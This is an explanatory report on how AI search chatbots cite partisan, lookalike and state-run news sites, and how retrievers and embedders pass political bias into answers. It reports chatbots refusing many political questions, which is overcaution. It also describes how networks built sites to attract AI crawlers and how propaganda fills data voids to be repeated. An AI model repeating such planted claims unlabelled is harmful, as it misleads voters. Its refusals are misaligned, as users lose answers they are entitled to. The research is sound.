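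Some individual issues changed more than these averages suggest. Adding X reduced the effect of opposing nuclear power on Communist recommendations from 90.5 to 66.9 points, but it raised the effect of supporting separate surnames from 28.2 to 45.9. A new source can therefore greatly change the advice some voters get without much changing the overall totals. The comparison does not fully isolate the effect of the source, because the prompt for the second version explicitly told Grok to search X.

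### What citations leave out

Most of this evidence comes from links in the answers, which are an incomplete record of what a model read. In the answers that Strauss and colleagues studied, Sonar typically visited ten relevant pages and cited five. Gemini typically visited four, but 92% of its answers contained no clickable citation. GPT-4o typically visited two and cited two, so it appeared to cite everything it read. The researchers suspect that OpenAI had removed uncited pages from the logs, partly because 7% of the model's citations led to pages that the logs didn't list.

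The number of links that products display also changes over time. In *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026), a study of how companies get AI engines to cite their pages, Gemini cited an average of 10.1 pages per answer in the summer of 2026, while Perplexity cited nothing in 96% of its answers. That is nearly the reverse of the pattern in spring 2025. The two studies used different questions, so they don't measure a trend, but a count of links clearly depends heavily on what the product displays. In the Japanese experiment, Gemini 2.5 Flash included links in only 0.1% of its answers, even with search switched on.

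A link doesn't prove that the cited page shaped the answer. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) tested 14 models that write research reports with sources. For 12 of them, more than 94% of links worked, and more than 80% of the leading models' links were on the right topic. Yet the cited page failed to support the claim in nearly half of cases. Some of those claims may have come from the model's weights or from a page the model read but didn't cite.

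### Left-leaning and right-leaning news sources

*News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (Yang, 2025) has the largest count of news citations by political leaning. It covers 366,087 citations in answers that OpenAI, Google and Perplexity models gave users between March and May 2025, and 9% of those citations were to news outlets. Yang scored each outlet by who shared its articles on Twitter, from −1 (only registered Democrats) to +1 (only registered Republicans), and classed scores between −0.33 and 0.33 as centrist.

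| Provider | Left-leaning | Centre | Right-leaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 14.5% | 85.2% | 0.3% |
| Google | 26.3% | 72.8% | 0.8% |
| Perplexity | 23.6% | 75.2% | 1.2% |

(Yang's text gives the centre shares of Google and Perplexity the other way round, but then the rows don't add up to 100%.)

Yang calls this a pronounced liberal bias. The gap between left and right is large, and it remained after Yang controlled for question type and topic. But most citations went to the centre, and the news agencies Reuters and AP made up 35% of OpenAI's news citations. The scores also describe an outlet's American audience, not its articles. They place Spain's *El País* and the Chinese portal Sina on the left, but an outlet's position in American politics is weak evidence of the slant of an answer in Spanish or Chinese. Most of the questions were about subjects such as technology and entertainment,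 so the shares may not apply to political questions.

Users' preferences did not correct the imbalance. In 1,534 comparisons between two answers that both cited news, the sources' political leaning did not significantly affect which answer users preferred.

### Why citation shares need a comparison

Citation shares of 24% for left-leaning outlets and 1% for right-leaning ones don't show whether the chatbot favoured the left, because that depends on which pages its search could return. Suppose a search for articles on the minimum wage could return 100 pages, with 30 from left-leaning outlets, 65 from the centre and 5 from the right. The chatbot would then be citing the left slightly less than its share of those pages (24% compared with 30%) and the right much less (1% compared with 5%). If only 10 of the pages came from the left, a chatbot with the same citation shares would be favouring the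 left heavily.

Yang did not measure which sources were available. The crawler data suggest that access alone can't explain the shortage of right-leaning citations, because only 4.1% of right-leaning outlets blocked GPTBot and even fewer blocked ChatGPT-User. Something later in the process probably matters more, such as the search engine's ranking, an embedder that favours one side's texts or the model's own selection. The two studies define political leaning differently, though, so this comparison is only a rough check.

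Models can favor some outlets over others even when articles from all sides are equally available. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) describes an experiment in which models had to choose one of three articles on the same event, from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet. The researchers then swapped the outlets' names but left the articles unchanged. Most models preferred articles that carried the name of a left-leaning or centrist outlet, whatever the article said. Telling them to avoid bias made little difference and sometimes strengthened the preference. Some of this preference may reflect the outlets' reputations for accuracy, which a reader might reasonably take into account.

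Researchers can also compare chatbots with ordinary search engines. Zhang and colleagues found that the AI engines were no more politically neutral than Google and Bing overall. Gemini often cited far-left sources, and Grok was the least neutral. ChatGPT cited Reuters and AP more than the ordinary engines did, while those engines gave more prominence to CNN, *USA Today* and the conservative opinion site Townhall. This comparison shows what a user gains or loses by switching from Google to a chatbot, but not that Google's results are fair.

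Search results may be politically skewed even when the query is neutral. For *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models*, Damião, Almeida and colleagues (2026) collected results for neutral questions before the 2024 European Parliament and US presidential elections. They counted how often parties appeared and compared this with an equal share for each political family, past election results, polls and news coverage. In Europe, search engines mentioned the far right more than any of these standards would predict. In the United States, 83% of the issues raised in Google's results mattered more to Republican voters, or 62% when the economy was excluded. Copilot, a Microsoft chatbot with live web access, raised much the same mix of issues as Microsoft's search engine, Bing.

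These results don't necessarily contradict Yang's, because one study measured the political leaning of sources and the other measured how often parties were mentioned. A left-leaning newspaper that publishes many articles about a far-right party raises both the left's share of sources and the far right's share of mentions.

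## Partisan and state-run sites in chatbot answers

A reader who follows a chatbot's link to the Japanese Communist Party's website can see who publishes it. Other political groups run sites that look like local newspapers and don't prominently name their backers, and some governments run outlets that look like independent news. When a chatbot summarises an article from such a site, the reader may get the claims without the signs that would have revealed who runs the site.

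These sites existed before chatbots could search the web. The Tow Center (2022), a journalism research centre at Columbia University, studied Metric Media, a network of more than 1,200 sites that claimed to fill the gaps left by shrinking local newspapers. Axios' *Democrats' swing-state local news ploy* (2022) describes a network of at least 51 sites, with names like the Milwaukee Metro Times, that mixed items about local sports teams with stories slanted towards Democrats. The Markup's *Could this mysterious California news site influence the 2026 election* (2026) covers the California Courier, a right-leaning site whose politics aren't obvious at a glance.

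### How a summary can hide a site's owner

Someone who browses a lookalike site may recognise it because the same candidate appears in every headline or the "About" page names a political group. A chatbot's search typically returns individual articles, so the model may receive only the text of one story, its web address and the name of the site. If the story doesn't mention who paid for it, the model can report the owner only if it learned about the site in training or runs another search. It then condenses the story into a sentence or two and places them beside sentences from other sources in the same even tone, which can remove loaded wording that might have made a reader suspicious.

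Chatbot answers usually include the name of the site, but the name may tell the reader little. During Alaska's 2026 Senate race, two new sites, The Alaska Independent and The Alaska Navigator, published political coverage. According to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026), American Independent Media ran the first and One Nation, a Republican-aligned group, ran the second. The Juneau Independent, which uncovered this, also had to explain that it had no connection with The Alaska Independent. The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* points out that chatbots often cite republished or AI-summarised copies of articles instead of the originals, which makes it harder to find out who did the reporting.

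A chatbot can link to a partisan site without giving a biased answer. Suppose a site secretly funded by a trade union reports that a higher minimum wage reduced staff turnover in local cafés. A chatbot could cite the site but warn that it has found no independent confirmation. It could repeat the claim as fact, with or without a link. Or it could adopt the site's slant by building the whole answer around benefits to workers, perhaps using only accurate facts. Audits that count links measure how often chatbots cite such sites, but they can easily overstate or understate how often chatbots repeat the sites' claims or adopt their slant.

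### NewsGuard's election audit

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, asked seven chatbots about the US midterm elections and published the results in Politico on September 25, 2026. Novaknown reports that 81 of the 168 answers (48.2%) cited at least one partisan site posing as local news. Only one of those 81 answers mentioned that a site it cited was partisan.

| Chatbot | Answers citing a partisan lookalike |
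|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 70.8% |
| Copilot | 54.2% |
| Perplexity | 54.2% |
| Claude | 50.0% |
| Gemini | 41.7% |
| Meta AI | 37.5% |
| Grok | 29.2% |

The percentages correspond to 24 answers per chatbot, so Claude and Gemini are only two answers apart.

The prompts involved twelve specific sites, six left-leaning and six right-leaning. Such prompts probably bring up those sites more often than a typical voter's question would, so the 48.2% is not an estimate for election answers in general. Left-leaning lookalikes appeared in 36.3% of answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%. This difference doesn't establish a left-leaning bias in the chatbots, because the progressive networks published much more often during the period, according to NewsGuard.

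NewsGuard did not measure how much the sites changed the answers, which would have required asking the same questions with the sites removed from the search results. In 13 answers (7.7%), a partisan site was the only source named in the text. Those answers are the most likely to have taken their content from the site, although some listed other links at the end.

NewsGuard has a commercial interest in these results because it benefits when people distrust the sources that other chatbots use. It sells a browser extension for $4.95 a month that displays its ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini, and Pew Research Center reports that it is launching a chatbot limited to sources it rates as reliable. NewsGuard analysts also wrote the Politico article, so there is good reason to look for similar findings from organisations that don't sell ratings.

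*Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude* (Werdmuller, 2026) quotes *Washington Post* tests of how often chatbots cited the Ballot Brief, an election site that one man, Ben Torres Ezrick, built with AI and runs. ChatGPT cited it in 22% of its answers about the election and Copilot in 75%. Claude first relied on voter guides from established nonprofits, but in the second round of tests it often linked to the Ballot Brief too. Werdmuller describes the site's owner as right-wing, so the left isn't the only side that has used this weakness.

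### A newspaper with one subject

NPR investigated a different set of sites in October 2026. It asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's ordinary search 37 questions, many about competitive races for the House of Representatives. Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News That Promote Democratic House Candidates* (2026) reports that ChatGPT cited these sites in 19 of its answers, about half. NPR asked each question only once, so another round could have given a noticeably different count.

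One of the sites was the Kalamazoo Beacon, which described itself as covering Kalamazoo and southwest Michigan. It had published 16 stories, all about Sean McCann, a Democratic candidate for the House. When NPR asked which candidates in McCann's district cared about affordability, ChatGPT listed him first, credited him with the "most detailed published affordability plan" and linked to the Beacon. That description may be accurate, but if a chatbot ranks candidates by how much detail it can find, the candidate with the most promotional pages has an advantage, regardless of whose plan is better.

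The Beacon was one of ten supposed local news sites that each promoted a single Democrat. They belonged to a group of 37 sites that the security firm VisionHeight identified. Registry data show that someone registered all 37 on September 15, 36 of them within eight minutes. ChatGPT was citing them five weeks later. It almost certainly found them through search, because sites that new are unlikely to have been in its training data.

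The operators had made the sites easy for chatbots to use by explicitly allowing many AI crawlers, presenting many articles as questions and answers, and including a plain-text file listing the sites' contents. Renée DiResta, who studies online influence at Georgetown University, told NPR that it makes sense for campaigns to adapt their message to chatbots, but that posing as a news outlet is deceptive.

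NPR couldn't find out who ran the network. The Democratic Party's House campaign committee and one of the promoted candidates, JoAnna Mendoza, denied involvement. ChatGPT therefore had little chance of naming the owner, but it could have said that the Beacon wrote about only one politician. NPR noted that most of the sites were openly partisan and linked to sources such as congressional voting records. A reader who opened one could notice the slant and check some of the claims, which is much harder from a summary.

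OpenAI told NPR that it acts to improve answers when people report problems. NPR then ran one query five more times. ChatGPT cited the Beacon every time, but only some of the answers described McCann's plan as the most detailed. Anyone counting only the links would have judged all five answers equally affected.

Gemini cited none of the sites, though it declined to answer seven of the questions. The sites also did not appear on Google's first page of search results or in the AI summaries above those results. Earlier in October at least one of the sites had appeared on Google's first page, above the election encyclopedia Ballotpedia. Google said it had detected a breach of its policies and acted on it. Google's action probably explains some of the difference from ChatGPT, since its AI products draw on the same ranking systems as its search engine.

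### False claims from China, Iran and Russia

Chatbots did better when NPR and NewsGuard tested them on state propaganda. NewsGuard supplied 15 false narratives that had first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026, and researchers wrote a neutral question and a leading one about each. In one example from NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), pro-Kremlin outlets accused Ukraine of damaging a historic Ukrainian monastery that Russia had shelled. The leading question asked why Ukraine had bombed it, and all six chatbots tested corrected the premise.

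Across the 30 questions, the chatbots debunked the false narratives about three-quarters of the time on average. To count as a debunking, an answer had to challenge the claim at the start, analyse it accurately somewhere in the text and reach the right conclusion. An answer that did only some of these was "muddled", which NPR also treated as a failure.

To compare chatbots with search engines, NPR counted only complete failures to challenge a claim. A search engine failed if the only relevant links on its first page repeated the falsehood uncritically. By this measure, the chatbots failed less often than the search engines, and the AI summaries above search results failed more often than either. Google's summaries debunked the claims most of the time, Bing's failed to do so most of the time, and DuckDuckGo's fell in between. Google showed a summary for all but three of the questions, and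 Bing for fewer than half.

The comparison sets a low standard for both search engines and chatbots. A page of search results passed if it contained one accurate link, even if the user was likely to click on a false one first. A chatbot could avoid a complete failure by adding a caveat late in its answer. For example, Meta AI attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. It didn't mention until the sixth paragraph that it had found no official confirmation. Google objected that the questions were rare and unlike normal use. That limits how far the results apply to everyday answers, but it doesn't explain why chatbots did better than search engines on the same questions.

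The chatbots cited state-controlled and state-aligned media about as often as search engines linked to them. Since the chatbots failed less often than the search engines, they must sometimes have used these sources without accepting their claims. When asked how many people had signed a petition against Taiwan's president, ChatGPT warned that the reported numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts. Claude's results were more worrying because state-aligned sources appeared more often in the answers where it failed to debunk the claim. Those sources may have misled the model, or they may have appeared mainly on subjects where it could find few others.

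Forum AI, a company that evaluates chatbots, counts an answer as flawed if it links to a foreign state outlet. Its *NewsBench* study collected 12,542 answers from four chatbots. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reports that 35% of the answers to foreign policy questions cited state-controlled media such as China's Global Times or Russia's RT, with ChatGPT at 51% and Grok at 44%. Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* puts the chance of a materially flawed answer about the midterms at 90%, but under the company's rule, an answer that cited Global Times to explain the Chinese government's position would count as flawed even if it labelled the source correctly.

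State media can also influence answers that contain no link to them. In a *Nature* study described by NPR, models gave more positive answers about China's government and leaders when asked in Chinese than in English. The researchers found a similar pattern for other countries with little media freedom and attributed it to government control of the press. NPR's own test used only English, so chatbots may do worse in other languages than its results suggest.

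### The Pravda network

The best-known dispute about state propaganda in chatbots concerns the Pravda network, a large group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in many languages. In March 2025 NewsGuard reported that ten leading chatbots had repeated false claims spread by the network about 33% of the time. An earlier NewsGuard report, *Top 10 generative AI models mimic Russian disinformation claims* (Sadeghi, 2024), had found that chatbots repeated stories from Moscow-made fake local news sites in a third of their answers. Many people took the 2025 figure as evidence of "LLM grooming", which means flooding the web with text so that language models will absorb it. An article on the national security site Lawfare argues that state-backed outlets often imitate legitimate media mainly to get false claims into AI models.

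A small audit by academic researchers later found much lower rates. *LLMs grooming or data voids* reports that 5% of answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked sites, usually with a warning that the source was disputed or unverified. Both these figures and NewsGuard's depend on which claims the researchers asked about and how they phrased the questions, so neither set describes ordinary use.

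According to the academic study, chatbots refer to such sites because of "data voids", subjects on which little credible information exists. When dozens of news reports and fact-checks discuss a rumour, some will probably rank near the top of the search results. But if only the Pravda network has written about it, the best matches all come from the network, and the model's context contains nothing to contradict them.

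Later evidence mostly supports this explanation. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, told NPR about a working paper in which AI tools gave inaccurate information more often when questionable sources were plentiful and reliable ones scarce. He and other researchers also found that fact-checking articles can greatly improve a model's answers once they enter its training data. NewsGuard (2025) reported that chatbots spread false claims in the news 35% of the time, about twice the rate of a year earlier, but that audit covered falsehoods of all kinds, so it is weak evidence about the Pravda network in particular. The 2026 test with NPR is more relevant to state propaganda, and its favourable result is harder to dismiss as marketing because NewsGuard helped produce it.

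A propagandist can exploit an information gap by being the first to write about an obscure subject, or create one by inventing an event that nobody else has covered. The academic study's subtitle, which attributes the references to "information gaps, not manipulation", therefore draws too sharp a contrast. The network that NPR investigated seems to have benefited from information gaps in American local politics. One of its sites, the Wolverine State Report, covered five candidates for Michigan city councils, and ChatGPT cited it for all five.

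If grooming had changed the models' weights by flooding the web, the models should repeat Russian claims even with search switched off or with good sources in the context. If data voids are the main cause, the false claims should appear mostly where coverage is thin and become rarer as journalists catch up. The evidence so far fits data voids better. It also suggests that chatbots are most vulnerable in the first hours or days of a false story, which the NPR test could easily have missed. NewsGuard had fact-checked every narrative in that test, and some were more than six months old.

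## How a retriever's lean passes into the answer

In a data void, a search can find only one side's pages. On most political subjects, though, both sides have published plenty, and the retriever ranks passages that answer the question equally well. If it consistently ranks one side's passages first, the model receives mostly that side's arguments. The effect on the answer varies by model. Researchers have measured it in small test systems, where they can replace the embedder, the corpus or the model while keeping the rest fixed.

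### Why equally relevant passages rank differently

The retriever returns the passages whose vectors point most nearly in the same direction as the question's vector. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| × |d|)

Here q is the question's vector and d is the passage's. The numerator is the sum of products that Lewis and colleagues used as a score. The denominator divides out the lengths, so the result depends only on the vectors' directions.

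Suppose an embedder represented each text with two numbers and gave a question about the effects of the minimum wage the vector (4, 3). A passage on living standards at (3, 4) would score 24/25 = 0.96, and a passage on job losses at (5, 0) would score 20/25 = 0.80. A system that retrieves one passage would give the model the first and drop the second, although both address the question. Real embedders use hundreds of unlabeled numbers, so nobody can identify a viewpoint by looking at a vector.

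Some of the ranking depends on features unrelated to politics. *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (2025) compared pairs of passages and found that embedders scored passages higher if they were short, put the relevant part early or matched the question's wording literally. If one side's writers get to the point sooner, or use the words most people type, their passages could rank higher even if the embedder has learned nothing about viewpoints.

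The side a question suggests can also affect which documents are retrieved. *Open-World Evaluation for Retrieving Diverse Perspectives* (2024) used questions with one supporting and one opposing answer. For every retriever tested, when the top five documents covered only one answer, it was significantly more often the supporting one. Someone who asks whether a higher minimum wage reduces employment may therefore get more pages supporting that claim than opposing it. Asking for the other side may not help much, because *Beyond Relevance* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found that retrievers had limited ability to detect subtle differences in the perspective a query asked for.

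### One score for every part of the system

In February 2025, Kim and colleagues posted the most detailed study of how such a lean reaches the answer. They applied their score, which runs from −1 (liberal) to +1 (conservative), to each part of a RAG system. The embedder's bias is the average score, across questions, of the passage it ranks first. The model's bias is the average score of its answers without any passage, and the system's bias is the average score of the model's answers with the top-ranked passage in its context.

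They also ran a gender version, on a scale from −1 (men) to +1 (women), with 145 test questions such as "Who is a famous athlete known for breaking multiple records?" Each could be answered correctly with either a man or a woman. The passages for these questions came from Wikipedia, while those for the 200 political questions came from a collection of social media posts, news articles and congressional newsletters.

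GPT-4o-mini labelled the passages. In a check on 100 political documents, its labels agreed with those of human judges 60% of the time, and the judges agreed with one another only 64% of the time. The embedder's political score is therefore rough.

The embedder, GTE-base, scored −0.43 on politics. Without retrieved passages, the three Llama 3.1 models and Mistral 7B scored between −0.81 and −0.89. With passages they scored around −0.5, so the retrieved text made them less liberal even though it leaned left itself. On gender, the embedder's score of −0.25 was closer to zero than any model's, but the models favoured men about as much with passages as without them.

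Kim and colleagues then fine-tuned the embedder in the opposite direction, so that questions moved closer to conservative passages, or to passages about women, and away from the others. They made 60 embedders for each question set by varying the method and amount of training. They connected 20 from each set of 60 to each of the six models, which gave 240 systems.

One question was about the role government should play in the move to renewable energy. The original embedder retrieved a passage in favour of government procurement of clean energy, and Llama 8B chose the public-investment answer. A tuned embedder retrieved a passage with the Republican case for free markets, and Llama 8B switched to the free-market answer. Gemma 9B still chose public investment when given the same Republican passage.

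### How much of the lean reaches the answer

For every model, the system's bias rose in a nearly straight line with the embedder's. Kim and colleagues describe the line as

R = s × E + L + ε

R is the system's bias, E is the embedder's bias, and L is the model's bias without passages. The sensitivity, s, is the slope of the line. If s is 1, any change in the embedder's bias reaches the answers in full, and if s is 0, none of it does. The error term, ε, covers everything else, such as irrelevant or low-quality passages.

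The paper plots the lines without giving their slopes, but we can estimate them from two reported points for each model: the system's bias (R) with the original embedder, and the embedder bias (E) at which the line crosses zero. For Llama 405B, R rises from −0.47 to 0 as E rises from −0.43 to 0.04, a slope of about 1.0. For Llama 8B, R rises by 0.50 as E rises by 0.83, a slope of about 0.6. If the passages for 10 questions in every 100 changed from liberal to conservative, about 10 of Llama 405B's answers would change too, but only about 6 of Llama 8B's.

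The last two columns of this table are estimates calculated in the same way and do not appear in the paper.

| Model | L, without passages | R, original embedder | E that balances the system | Slope s | R if E were 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | −0.85 | −0.50 | 0.40 | 0.60 | −0.24 |
| Llama 70B | −0.89 | −0.50 | 0.11 | 0.93 | −0.10 |
| Llama 405B | −0.81 | −0.47 | 0.04 | 1.00 | −0.04 |
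| Gemma 9B | −0.14 | −0.25 | 0.43 | 0.29 | −0.13 |
| Gemma 27B | 0.00 | −0.02 | −0.22 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Mistral 7B | −0.81 | −0.52 | 0.53 | 0.54 | −0.29 |

The estimates rest on only two points, and the original embedder may lie slightly off the fitted line. Still, they agree with Kim and colleagues' results from all 20 embedders, in which Llama 405B is more sensitive than Llama 8B and Mistral, and the Gemma models are the least sensitive. The same calculation for gender gives slopes between 0.8 and 1.1, which fits their finding that all six models are highly sensitive on gender.

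The last column is harder to reconcile with the formula. With a neutral embedder, s × E is zero, so R should equal L plus the error term. But Llama 405B's bias is −0.81 without passages and about −0.04 with a neutral embedder, so the error term has to be 0.77. It is 0.79 for Llama 70B, 0.61 for Llama 8B and 0.52 for Mistral. Without the error term, the formula would imply that no embedder could bring Llama 8B's bias to zero, because E would have to be 1.4 and its maximum is 1.

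Kim and colleagues acknowledge that R doesn't equal L at this point, but they attribute the difference to noise. In four of the six models, however, the shift is more than half a point in the same direction, which looks more like a missing part of the formula. The passage probably partly replaces the model's own leaning instead of adding to it. The prompt with a passage encourages this by telling the model to choose the best answer "based on the CONTEXT".

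A weighted average, R = sE + (1 − s)L, would express that idea, and it comes within about 0.1 of the last column for all six models. The formula doesn't work for gender, where a neutral embedder would still leave the systems at −0.3 to −0.4 despite slopes near 1. One possible reason is that a passage about nobody in particular counts as neutral, but the model must still name someone. The straight line is therefore well supported, but a deployer can't work out where it lies by testing the model without passages alone.

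### Why the balancing embedder leans the other way

Most of the systems would still lean towards liberal answers, or towards men, if their passages were balanced on average. To balance the answers, the passages have to lean the other way. On gender, all six models needed an embedder that favoured women, by 0.32 to 0.38. On politics, five of the six needed one that favoured conservative passages, though Llama 405B needed hardly any tilt. Gemma 27B was the exception, but its result means little because its answers were already balanced and barely changed with the embedder's lean. A small measurement error would therefore greatly change the estimate of the lean it needed.

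Sometimes no embedder can offset a model's bias. Kim and colleagues could not balance the political answers of Qwen 2 7B, which had a strong liberal bias and very low sensitivity to the embedder's bias.

Tilting the embedder also makes it slightly worse at finding relevant text. On a set of standard search tests, where 1 is a perfect top result, the original embedder scored 0.526. The embedders that balanced gender scored at least 0.519, and those that balanced politics scored between 0.481 and 0.526. The paper calls the loss minimal, which is fair for most of them, but the one that suited Llama 8B scored about 9% lower than the original.

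Two methods that didn't change the embedder's weights did worse. One amplified the part of each question's vector that pointed towards the word "republican", and the search score fell as low as 0.369. The other picked at random from the top three or eight passages, which changed almost nothing because most of those passages leaned the same way.

The embedder bias needed for neutral answers differs by model. An embedder with a bias of 0.53 balances Mistral, but the estimated slope implies it would push Llama 405B about 0.5 to the right. A deployer who switched models but kept the embedder could create a new slant while trying to stay neutral.

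An embedder's bias also depends on the corpus and the questions. In *ReFaRAG*, Zhao, Efthymiou and colleagues tested the same embedder, GTE-base, on different questions and a corpus split evenly between liberal and conservative statements, and measured a bias of −0.17 instead of −0.43.

Kim and colleagues built two collections, of 352 and 2,564 passages, and varied the share from each side. The balancing embedder still worked when the mix was slightly uneven, but larger imbalances shifted the answers. The only way they offer to identify the right embedder before deployment is to test candidates on a similar model, corpus and set of questions. A company could do this for its own document archive, but for live web search, where the pages change daily, it would have to keep repeating the test.

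Another objection to the remedy is that readers who open the citations would find a selection that the deployer had deliberately skewed to offset the model's bias.

### What a score of zero leaves out

A balanced score is an average over many questions, so a system can reach zero by giving liberal answers to half of them and conservative answers to the other half, even though no user gets a balanced answer. The political questions also offer only two answers, so a model can't take a middle position or present both sides.

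Retrieving a single passage is another simplification, and it probably exaggerates the retriever's influence, because the context then contains only the side that ranks first. *Retrieval Sensitivity to Identity Signals in Queries* (2026) instead scores the whole retrieved set, as the share of right-leaning articles minus the share of left-leaning ones. Two articles from the right, five from the left and three from the centre would score 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3. That study tests for a different fault, a score that changes when the query itself leans left or right.

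Deployed systems also often rewrite the question before searching. *Masking or Mitigating?* (2026) points out that this rewriting could amplify or reduce an embedder's biases, so results from unedited questions may not apply to these systems.

### Controlling several passages without retraining

In *ReFaRAG*, Zhao, Efthymiou and colleagues left the embedder unchanged and added a reranker, a step that reorders or replaces passages after retrieval. They divided the corpus by political side, and the embedder found the best match in each half. The reranker then picked one of the two, choosing the conservative passage with a set probability m. The expected bias of the passages is E = 2m − 1, so a probability of 70% gives 0.4. The bias of four models' answers again varied linearly with the bias of the passages.

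In May 2026 the team extended this to two, three or five passages. Zhao, Efthymiou and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, use the formula

R = w₁E₁ + w₂E₂ + … + wₖEₖ + b

E₁ is the average bias of the passages in the first position, w₁ is the model's sensitivity to that position, and k is the number of passages. The last term, b, is the bias that remains when the passages in every position are balanced. The researchers estimate b from the system's answers rather than assuming it equals the model's unaided bias. This estimate avoids the difficulty with the earlier formula.

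In their gender test, the corpus of biographies scored −0.49, or about three men for every woman. The embedder's top passage scored −0.80, or nine men for every woman, so retrieval made the imbalance worse. Without passages, Llama 8B chose almost evenly between a named man and a named woman (−0.07). With one passage it scored −0.80, the same as the retriever, and with five it scored −0.66. The prompt again told the model to answer from the context, so these figures probably overstate the effect in a chatbot that is freer to weigh its sources.

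To estimate the weights, the researchers ran each model with many arrangements of passages from the two sides, including 243 with five passages. On political questions, the formula explained 90% to 99% of the variation in arrangements not used to fit it. It was less reliable for gender questions with five passages, explaining 40% for Gemma. On politics, Llama and Gemma depended most on the first passages, while Qwen weighted all of them about equally. Each passage had less influence when there were more of them.

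Their algorithm, FARO, uses the weights to choose passages. It raises the relevance scores of passages that would reduce the predicted bias and lowers the scores of those that would increase it, with larger adjustments where the model is more sensitive. Suppose a liberal passage has a similarity of 0.85, a conservative one has 0.84, and the adjustment is 0.02. The scores become 0.83 and 0.86, so the conservative passage moves ahead. A liberal passage at 0.95 would have stayed ahead. FARO tries 81 settings and keeps the most relevant selection whose predicted bias is within 0.1 of zero.

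The table shows the measured bias with five passages, before and after reranking. Relevance is 1 if the system used the most relevant of 20 candidate passages and 0 if it used the least relevant.

| Model | Political bias | Relevance | Gender bias | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.25 → 0.04 | 1.00 | −0.66 → −0.13 | 0.99 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.14 → −0.13 | 1.00 | −0.42 → −0.25 | 0.97 |
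| Mistral 7B | −0.37 → 0.08 | 0.89 | −0.50 → −0.15 | 0.91 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −0.42 → −0.04 | 0.88 | −0.48 → −0.09 | 0.95 |

The measured bias ended within 0.1 of zero in 17 of the 24 combinations of model, question type and number of passages. Political reranking failed for Gemma because the formula wrongly predicted that Gemma's bias was already small enough, so FARO left the most relevant passages in place. Relevance fell most for Qwen with three political passages, to 0.81. The relevance figures come from the embedder's own similarity scores, so they don't show whether the answers became less accurate or less useful.

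Refusals complicate the comparison because they count as zero, the same score as perfect balance. Without passages, Gemma's political score was a mild −0.10, but it refused 89% of the questions. Its score on those it answered works out at about −0.9. Among the questions Mistral answered, its bias fell from about −0.65 to −0.32 when it was given one passage. Its overall score still became more biased, going from −0.23 to −0.32, because it refused about two-thirds of the questions without the passage and none with it. Zhao and colleagues warn against treating refusals as fairness.

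The language models in these experiments date from 2024 or earlier, and most are small, so the slopes and weights can't be applied to the chatbots people use now. FARO would also need a political label for every passage it might retrieve, and enough relevant passages on both sides. In a data void, it would have nothing to replace the passages it moved down.

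## What the model takes from the passages it reads

Kim and colleagues found that two models can answer differently after reading the same passage. Researchers study how a model uses passages by keeping the passages fixed and checking which of their claims the model repeats in its answer.

### When a passage contradicts what the model learned

The simplest tests give a model a statement that contradicts a well-known fact. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, gave 31 models false statements such as "The capital of Poland is London" and then asked for the capital of Poland. Larger models tended to give the answer learned in training more often. But when a fluent paragraph elaborated on the false claim, all 31 models became more likely to repeat it, by a median of 19 percentage points.

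Other results varied from model to model. Rephrasing the question shifted one model's rate of giving the learned answer by at least 80 percentage points. Fine-tuning made the Qwen3 models rely more on the context, while the Ministral models trained to follow instructions relied on it less than the versions without instruction training.

An earlier experiment cited in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) found that models followed fluent false passages 96% of the time. *Task Matters* (2025) reports that models fell back on learned knowledge more often when a passage was less plausible. A slanted article about the minimum wage is normally both fluent and plausible, and it may not contradict anything the model has learned. Its claims should therefore be more likely to appear in the answer than a claim that London is in Poland.

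### When the passages contradict each other

A search on a disputed subject usually returns passages from both sides. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (Naphade, 2026) collected web passages for 1,635 contested yes-or-no questions, such as whether nuclear power counts as renewable. When four models were given all the passages for a question, their answers matched the majority of passages 68% to 73% of the time.

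Naphade then gave the models up to ten passages that all opposed their initial answer. Distinct passages reversed 63% to 68% of the answers, while paraphrases of a single passage reversed 70% to 77%. The paraphrases contained no new evidence, so the models apparently treated repetition as agreement. The effect was weaker when the context already contained one passage from each side. It was also modestly weaker in larger models, with the fitted curve giving an average change in probability of about 18 points for a model with 1 billion parameters and 12 points for one with 70 billion.

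Asking a model which passage most influenced its answer is unreliable. Llama 3.1 70B correctly named the passage whose removal would change its answer most in only 26% of cases, compared with about 11% for guessing among the roughly nine passages per question.

Models take some account of where a claim comes from. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 models conflicting tables about fictional people and places, each attributed to a fictional source. The models generally favoured government agencies, then newspapers, over private individuals and social media users. But when the same social media user's table appeared twice, the models switched to that version. When a single table was attributed to two users, they mostly kept to the government's version, so the extra copy of the text mattered more than the extra supporter. Telling the models to ignore repetition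 helped only partly. Their sensitivity to repetition could give an advantage to claims that many sites republish, such as those of the Pravda network.

Newer models differ widely in what they respond to. *What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) tested 13 models on scenarios in which two sources disagreed and one had a better record of accuracy. It measured how far the models' choices moved when the records were swapped. Separate comparisons changed whether reports rested on independent evidence, and the order of the text. The table gives the effects in percentage points for six of the models. The sign shows the direction of an effect, so a large negative number is also a strong effect.

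| Model | Identified the better record | Effect of swapping records | Effect of independence | Effect of text order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
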